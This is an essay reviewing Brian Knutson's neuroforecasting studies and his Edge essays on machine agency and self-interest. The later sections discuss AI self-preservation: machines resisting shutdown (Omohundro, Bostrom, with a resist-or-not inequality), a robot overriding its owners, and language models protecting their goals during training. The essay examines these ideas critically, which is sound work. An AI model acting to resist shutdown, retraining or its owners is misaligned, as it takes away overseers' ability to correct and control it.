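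Flexible analysis is a problem here too. The researchers fixed the brain regions in advance, but for each region they gave the model activity from the moments when it had differed between successful and unsuccessful projects. If no moment stood out, they used the average activity across all moments. This favors any region that happens to show a difference, and could exaggerate the contrast between the accumbens and the medial prefrontal cortex.

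In two later studies, insula activity also helped forecast people's behavior. Tong and colleagues (2020), in *Brain activity forecasts video engagement in an internet attention market*, scanned volunteers as they watched YouTube clips they could skip after a few seconds. Higher accumbens activity and lower insula activity at the start of a clip forecast more viewing of it on YouTube, but the volunteers' stated wish to watch it did not.

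Stock prices are a harder test, because traders who spot a pattern tend to remove it by trading on it. In *Brain activity foreshadows stock price dynamics*, Stallen, Borg and Knutson (2021) found that insula activity forecast when a price was about to reverse direction, and replicated this in a preregistered experiment with different people and stocks. Accumbens activity forecast the direction of prices only in the first experiment. Knutson says in the podcast that even 54% accuracy would be valuable in a market where everyone else gets 50%. On even bets of a dollar, it would earn eight cents a bet on average, before costs.

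### Why brain activity might beat the choice

It seems odd that part of a decision should forecast the market better than the decision itself. Knutson's explanation divides a choice into stages. An offer first evokes a quick feeling, which he links to the accumbens and insula. The medial prefrontal cortex then combines that feeling with memories, plans and circumstances, and the result moves the person to act. He thinks the early feelings are much the same from one person to the next, while the later considerations are personal. Genevsky, Tong and Knutson (2025), in *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice*, put this in economists' terms:

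value of an option to a person = shared part + personal part

Suppose a film about student debt has a shared value of 2. Students add 3 because the subject affects them, and older viewers subtract 1 because it doesn't, so students value the film at 5 and older viewers at 1. Asking more students won't correct the error, because they all add the same 3. A measure that picked up only the shared 2 would rank this film against others more fairly for both groups.

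Marketing researchers had raised a good objection with Knutson. If the people in the scanner resembled the market, their choices should be enough to predict it, and if they didn't, it was unclear why their brain activity would help. To test this, Genevsky and colleagues reused scans from the crowdfunding and video studies and recruited new online panels of 2,956 and 992 people to judge the same films and clips. They then ranked the panel members by how closely they matched the scanned group on traits such as age, education and employment.

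In the crowdfunding study, the link between the scanned group's choices and the panel's weakened from 0.44 in the most similar quarter of the panel to 0.28 in the least similar. The link between accumbens activity and the panel's choices stayed about the same, at 0.61 and 0.64. Accumbens responses to a given film were also more similar across people than medial prefrontal responses were. The explanation predicts all of these results. This time, the researchers used the same fixed time window for both regions.

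The video results fit less well. The scanned group's choices were almost unrelated to the panel's even in the most similar quarter (0.07), so a difference in demographics can't be the main reason those choices forecast badly. Differences between the tasks may matter more. The panels also represented real markets poorly, since their preferences correlated only 0.12 with the original Kickstarter outcomes and 0.24 with the YouTube ones. If two markets for the same films barely agree, it isn't clear what a "general" forecast predicts. The study also reused scans in which accumbens activity had already been shown to forecast market outcomes, so it tests how far the effect extends but doesn't replicate it in new scans.

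Accumbens activity is not always the best predictor, either. In 2012 Falk and colleagues found that medial prefrontal activity could forecast which antismoking advertisements would bring more calls to a help line. Scholz and colleagues (2025), including Knutson, pooled 16 neuroimaging studies in *Brain activity explains persuasive message effectiveness* and linked effective messages to activity associated with thinking about other people as well as with reward. Pooling partly solves the problem of too few items per study, although many of the researchers were re-examining their own data.

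Knutson and his colleagues therefore also consider a rival explanation, which they call "market matching". On this view, the accumbens forecasts markets in which people seek something pleasant, the insula would do better for insurance, and the medial prefrontal cortex would do better where time or other people matter. Market matching fits the evidence better than the idea that early feelings always generalise best. But it is also easier to fit to any result after the fact, so it will be convincing only if researchers name the region before they see the outcome. Srirangarajan and colleagues (2026) have since applied the approach to wildlife pictures in *Neural activity reveals how wildlife imagery evokes engagement on social media*. Such pictures could be an instructive test because a picture of a shark can thrill and alarm people at once.

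### From activity back to feeling

A forecast can work even if nobody knows what the brain activity means, but Knutson's explanation depends on reading accumbens activity as excitement and insula activity as something closer to anxiety. Neuroscientists call this reverse inference, and it is risky because most regions become active for many reasons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the insula is active in 80% of anxious moments and 40% of other moments, and that people are anxious a fifth of the time. Out of 100 moments, the insula will be active in 16 anxious ones and 32 others. Someone who concludes from an active insula that a person is anxious would be wrong two times out of three.

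Knutson and Srirangarajan accept part of this. They would infer negative arousal from insula activity only relative to accumbens activity, since the insula also responds to possible gains. They also concede that the links between deep brain activity and reported feelings are often fragile and not large. But they say that when the two disagree, brain activity may be the better measure of what a person feels. They cite stimulant users whose accumbens responses to drug cues predicted relapse when their reported feelings did not.

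That example shows that the brain measure predicts behaviour, not that it measures a feeling. In the crowdfunding study, people's ratings of positive arousal were strongly related to their own funding decisions but did not forecast outcomes on Kickstarter, whereas accumbens activity did. If accumbens activity is positive arousal, the ratings should have had some forecasting power too. Perhaps people remembered their feelings badly, since they gave the ratings after the scan. Or the accumbens signal that generalises may be something other than a feeling, such as attention to whatever looks promising. Knutson says in the podcast that his group is now asking people about their feelings while measuring their brain activity, which could help decide between these explanations.

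### Costs, marketers and money

In 2025, Genevsky and colleagues resampled their volunteers and found that 20 to 25 people were enough for a stable forecast. A study is therefore less expensive than it sounds, though it would still cost far more than a survey. Recording electrical activity from the scalp (EEG) is cheaper, but results so far are uneven. *Predicting entrepreneur fundraising success from focus group EEG data*, published in January 2026, reports that one EEG measure correlated 0.66 with the money that pitches raised, against 0.46 for viewers' own predictions. The reported significance levels imply only about 14 pitches, far too few to establish that the EEG measure is the better predictor. An earlier EEG study of film trailers explained less than 2% of the variation in its outcomes, according to *Your Brain on the Movies*.

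Knutson told the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute that, as far as he knows, marketers don't use his kind of forecasting, because it takes expertise and large machines. He expects it to be most useful for new products in very uncertain markets, where existing forecasts are bad. He says his group has unpublished data in which responses to trailers forecast films' first-month box office. New products seem a sensible place to look, because the case for scanning is weakest where a seller already has sales records or can try two versions of an advertisement on real customers.

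If marketers adopted the method, they could use it to influence people as well as to forecast what they want. Kuhnen and Knutson suggested in 2005 that casinos give guests free drinks and surprise gifts because expecting a reward makes people more likely to take risks. The 2025 paper describes shared components of choice as possible "levers for intervention", such as the happy faces in loan appeals, which raise accumbens activity and attract more money. This is fairly harmless on Kiva, but the same technique would also work for a payday lender.

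Knutson defends neuroforecasting on the grounds that it averages over a group and so exposes no individual, and says he would rather publish such findings than have a company discover them and keep them secret. He was shocked to learn that he spent four hours a day on his phone, and he hopes the research could also help people resist products designed to hold their attention. But publication also informs the companies, which have more staff than their customers do to act on the findings. He admits that he has no clear line between acceptable and unacceptable uses.

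Knutson says that he is "not rich", is hesitant about trying to profit from the applications and does not use the method to play the stock market, though he jokes that he might. His curriculum vitae lists two grants from the investor education fund of FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulatory body. One of them, in 2010, funded research on who is vulnerable to financial fraud.

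## Self-interest and agency in machines: the Edge essays

Fifteen years before the podcast, Knutson was already complaining in public about the hours he lost online, in an answer to the annual question on Edge. John Brockman founded Edge in 1996, according to Long Now's *edge question 02013* (2013). Knutson's curriculum vitae lists an answer for every year from 2009 to 2017. He wrote them for general readers, and he is blunter in them about what he thinks minds are for than in his journal articles.

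### Nine answers

In the title of his 2009 answer, Knutson asked whether targeted stimulation could bring about "psychological optimization". In *Replicability* (2011), he complained that scientists respect repeatable experiments but don't usually reward them. *Expected Value (and beyond)* (2012) discusses the rule Pascal and Fermat worked out in 1654 for pricing a gamble. *Metaworry* (2013) is about worrying over the wrong dangers, and *Future Self-Continuity* (2017) is about how connected people feel to the person they will be in five years.

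In *Hijacking the Future Self* (2010), Knutson estimated that he spent at least half his waking life on the Internet, and described sitting down to a task and getting up hours later without having done it. His explanation borrows from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who treated a person's present and future selves as different people. Knutson feared that the Internet is too fast to let people slow down and consider their future selves, as a student must to skip celebrity gossip when a term paper is due. He noted that people who feel less connected to their future selves have less money in the bank, but this doesn't show that the Internet weakens the connection.

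In *Emotion is Peripheral* (2014), Knutson argued that science should retire the idea in the title. One version is William James's theory that fear starts in the body. When we meet a bear, the heart pounds, and the feeling follows. Knutson sided with James's Harvard colleague Walter Cannon, who held that the brain produces both the feeling and the pounding. Cannon pointed to cats that still showed emotional responses to brain stimulation after damage to the spinal cord. This suggests that such responses don't depend on signals from most of the body, though it doesn't prove that the cats felt emotion.

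Knutson also argued against the belief that emotion merely disturbs thinking or follows it. He wrote that behaviourists pictured the mind as a set of reflexes and left emotion out, while cognitive scientists pictured it as a computer and nearly ignored emotion. He preferred the Tibetan Buddhist Wheel of Life, in which animals representing passionate attachments sit at the hub and drive everything else. Findings like his own on anticipation support this view, because a feeling that precedes a choice can't be a reaction to its outcome.

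*Deep Science* (2016) argues for linking levels of analysis. Knutson's examples of "broad" science include attempts to build a digital model of every component in a brain circuit. He considered such work necessary but thought that bridging levels might bring useful results sooner. He had made a related point about machines the year before, when he argued that duplicating a person's software would not be enough without the hardware it runs on.

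### Automata, agents and blame

Edge's question for 2015 was "What do you think about machines that think?" Nearly 200 people answered, according to *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI* (2015), a guide from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The prompt mentioned superintelligence, the end of the human race and whether machines might expect civil rights. In *The Robot With A Hidden Agenda* (2015), Knutson began by asking why anyone should think about what a machine thinks.

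Knutson answers that people ponder the thoughts of things they consider agents. An agent acts on its own agenda, while an automaton carries out its creator's wishes, even if the creator is far away or long dead. He ties this difference to blame, which falls on the agent itself when an agent misbehaves but on the creator when an automaton does.

Blame is a poor guide to agency. A dog that bites the postman is pursuing its own agenda by any ordinary standard, but its owner is liable for the injury. Nobody holds rats morally responsible either, although the rats in Knutson's early experiments plainly sought out what they liked. To deserve blame, a creature probably also has to understand what it is doing and why it is wrong. A machine could therefore have an agenda long before it made sense to blame it, and until then its makers and owners would still have to answer for what it did.

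Knutson's next premise is that people distinguish agents from other things quickly and naturally, and may even have specialised brain circuits for inferring what others feel and think. Designers can exploit this by making a machine that looks like us, responds to feedback or moves on its own. Because the impression of agency is so easy to create, Knutson asks what a machine would need to actually be an agent.

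Knutson considers physical likeness, self-awareness and self-interest, and suggests that the first two may not be necessary. Jacques de Vaucanson's eighteenth-century mechanical duck seemed to eat, digest and excrete, but it was still not a duck. Many people fear that a machine that takes in enough information will become self-aware and start to act for itself. Knutson replies that robots have apparently learned to recognise themselves in mirrors and sense the position of their limbs, but have not revolted.

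The duck and the mirror robots show that likeness and self-awareness are not *sufficient* for agency, but Knutson needs to show that they are not *necessary*. For likeness, he would need an example of an agent that is nothing like us, such as an octopus. It is harder to show that self-awareness isn't necessary. Knutson's best argument is that people don't have to know their own goals, because emotions can stand in for them. But someone who eats without thinking about survival still knows that they are hungry, so they can be unaware of why evolution gave them an appetite without lacking self-awareness.

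### Survival processors

That leaves self-interest. Knutson writes that people are "survival processors" rather than mere information processors, because they prefer to attend to and act on whatever helps them survive and reproduce. Self-interest gives them a single way to rank almost any input, from the smell of smoke to a job offer. He tentatively concludes that self-interest "might provide a necessary building block of agency", and that a machine with both self-interest and the ability to adapt to changing opportunities and threats "might develop agency".

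This looks like a reversal of the 2014 essay, in which he listed the "self-interested rational actor" among the inadequate pictures of the mind, unless he was objecting only to the word "rational". Economists' rational actor calculates what is best for it, while Knutson's survival processor acts on feelings of excitement or anxiety, which natural selection has shaped to serve its interests on average.

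Knutson and Srirangarajan's 2019 chapter presents much the same idea as a "hedonic sharpener", a system that puts fast, useful action ahead of accuracy. But they allow that processing information and sharpening feelings can work together, one after the other, so the contrast between the two is less stark than in the essay. They also replace survival and procreation with "inclusive fitness", which counts the reproduction of relatives as well as one's own.

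Counting relatives helps answer the objection that people sometimes die for others. Full siblings share half their genes on average, so someone who dies saving three siblings from a fire preserves an average of 3 × ½ = 1.5 copies of each of their own genes and loses one. Selection can favour a willingness to do this, even though the rescuer doesn't survive to benefit. It doesn't explain dying for a stranger. Knutson could reply that emotions are only stand-ins, and that an attachment which evolved to protect family can extend to a comrade or a cause. This is plausible as history, but it concedes a lot, because if the person is acting on an attachment to someone else, an agenda can be fully one's own without being about oneself.

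Few people would say that a chess program has an agenda, even though it has a goal and finds moves its programmers would never have thought of. This seems to support Knutson, since the program has no stake in surviving, but it may seem like an automaton because it responds only to the board. A robot whose only goal was to keep a forest from burning might learn for decades, override its owners when they wanted to light a campfire, and drive into the flames when that would save more trees. It would have no self-interest, but "automaton" seems the wrong word for it.

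Knutson's own example of self-interest in software is the computer virus, with its "simple drives to survive and spawn". In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a similar program, a worm, onto the early Internet. The worm checked whether a computer already had a copy, but Morris feared that administrators would fake the answer, so he had it stay one time in seven regardless. Copies piled up until many machines became unusable. Morris hadn't intended this, but a court still convicted him. Knutson can fairly reply that he requires a machine to learn and adapt, and the worm could do neither. The forest robot is a more serious problem for him, because it suggests that a machine could be an agent without self-interest.

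### Building the robot

Knutson thinks building a self-interested robot would "seem straightforward". Its makers would give it the goals of surviving and procreating, let it learn what promotes those goals, and motivate it to keep acting on what it learns.

A robot can't learn to survive by trial and error if the first serious error destroys it. Knutson wrote in 2013 that worry lets people avoid death "without having to experience it first", and a robot would need something similar, such as an alarm that responds to heat or a low battery. But it would protect itself only against dangers its alarms could detect, which might not be the most serious ones. Human worry can be misdirected in the same way. People have phobias of snakes and heights, but heart disease and car accidents kill far more of them. Knutson feared that this "worry gap" would widen as computers and algorithms helped to change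 the threats people face.

The makers of a self-interested robot would also have to decide what counts as its survival. People care less about their future selves than their present ones. Knutson describes brain-imaging research in which part of the medial frontal cortex was more active when people thought about themselves than about strangers, with activity for their future selves in between. People whose response to their future self was closer to their response to their present self were more willing to wait for a reward. The question is stranger for a robot, because its makers can back it up and upgrade it. If any copy counts as the same robot, it has little reason to avoid a car crusher, but if only the version now running counts, it has a reason to resist every upgrade.

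Knutson says that self-interest would flip the order of Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics but not change their content. In his paraphrase, robots must not harm humans, must help them, and must protect themselves, with earlier laws overriding later ones. Asimov's second law, as published in 1942, requires robots to *obey* humans, and the difference matters once the order changes. Suppose an owner tells a robot to break a neighbour's arm. Asimov's robot refuses, and it still refuses if self-protection moves to the top of the list. But if the whole list is reversed, obedience outranks avoiding harm, and the robot breaks the arm as long as it runs no risk itself. Knutson specifies only that a self-interested robot would protect itself before helping humans or averting harm to them.

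Asimov's robots already protect themselves. In his story "Runaround", the makers of an expensive robot have strengthened its third law, which tells it to protect itself, and a man sends it, without much urgency, to fetch selenium from a dangerous pool. It ends up circling the pool at the distance where the danger and the order balance. The men treat this as a fault to fix and don't suspect the robot of a hidden agenda. So on Knutson's account, whether people suspect a robot of a hidden agenda must depend on the priority its makers give to self-protection.

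This exposes a problem with his definitions. If engineers install a survival goal, the robot is arguably still acting at the behest of its creators, "removed in space or time". Knutson could answer that evolution installed our survival goal, and we count as agents. That is a good answer, but it means that an agenda's origin can't determine whether it is one's own. The deciding factor would instead be whether the machine pursues the goal even against its makers' wishes, and doing so is also what makes it dangerous.

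Knutson advises thinking twice before building such a robot, because its interests can conflict with people's. MIRI excerpts more specific answers from two computer scientists. Joshua Bongard wrote that we would learn the most about how things can think from machines commanded to "survive, reproduce, and improve", but would probably have very little time to learn it. Thomas Dietterich considered reproduction with autonomy the dangerous step in any runaway growth of machine intelligence, and wanted to limit the resources that a system could give its offspring. Hannay (2015) was less worried in *Don't Just Think, Feel*, arguing that machines would have to become more like us to be a real threat and that almost no one was trying to build such machines.

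Knutson ends by asking, "don't we have enough of these robots already?" He may mean computer viruses, which he has just mentioned. More likely he means that people, his readers included, are the robots with hidden agendas. Shortly before, he asks whether self-interested robots should act without awareness of why they do so, and he has already described humans in nearly those words.

### Would a machine protect itself anyway?

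Knutson treats self-interest as something engineers would have to add. In "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that it would tend to emerge even if nobody built it in. His example was a chess-playing robot that, without special precautions, would resist being turned off because it couldn't win games while off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the point in "The Superintelligent Will" (2012), arguing that almost any goal that extends into the future gives an agent a reason to keep existing so that it can pursue that goal.

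Let *p* be the chance that the goal succeeds if the machine keeps running, *q* the chance if someone switches it off, *V* the value of success and *c* the cost of resisting. The machine has a reason to resist when

(*p* − *q*) × *V* > *c*

If a robot would win 90% of its games and forfeits when it is off, *p* − *q* is 0.9. If an equally strong program can take over its games, *q* is also 0.9, and the robot no longer has this reason to resist being switched off. Knutson's self-interested robot would still have a reason to resist, since a replacement's victories do nothing for its own survival. The two kinds of self-protection can look identical when no replacement is on offer.

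The psychologist Steven Pinker took the opposite side in his own 2015 Edge answer, "Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating". He argued that being intelligent is different from wanting something, and that the urge to dominate comes from the evolution of one primate species. Joscha Bach, in MIRI's selection, likewise attributes the human desire for self-preservation to evolution. Knutson could accept this, since his recipe is needed only if intelligence doesn't produce the drive by itself. But it doesn't answer Omohundro, whose robot has no evolved urge and resists being switched off because it could then no longer play chess. A better reply to Omohundro is that an ordinary chess program evaluates only board positions, so it doesn't take its own shutdown into account. His argument applies to machines that can represent being switched off and plan around it.

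Language models come closer to that description, since they can at least describe being switched off or retrained. If a model decided through its own reasoning to protect its goals during training, it wouldn't need a built-in survival drive, so declining to build Knutson's robot might not prevent the conflict he feared. But the model wouldn't be self-interested in his sense if the goals it protected were its makers'.

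Some researchers want to add the drive deliberately. In "Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines" (2019), Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed robots with vulnerable bodies that must keep their internal conditions within safe limits, as living things do. They hoped this vulnerability would give the machines an equivalent of feeling, and with it better reasons to act. The proposal is close to Knutson's recipe, though it leaves out procreation, and he would probably dispute its emphasis on the body. In his 2014 essay he argued that bodily signals are too slow and unspecific to produce rapid emotions, which suggests that the important part of a feeling machine would be its equivalent of a brain.

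Knutson's January 2026 curriculum vitae lists no later commentary on machines. In a 2025 podcast from the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute, the host mentions Asimov, but only to compare neuroforecasting to "psychohistory", the fictional science in Asimov's *Foundation* novels that predicts the future of whole civilisations. Knutson replies that his group may be able to predict a couple of months ahead.
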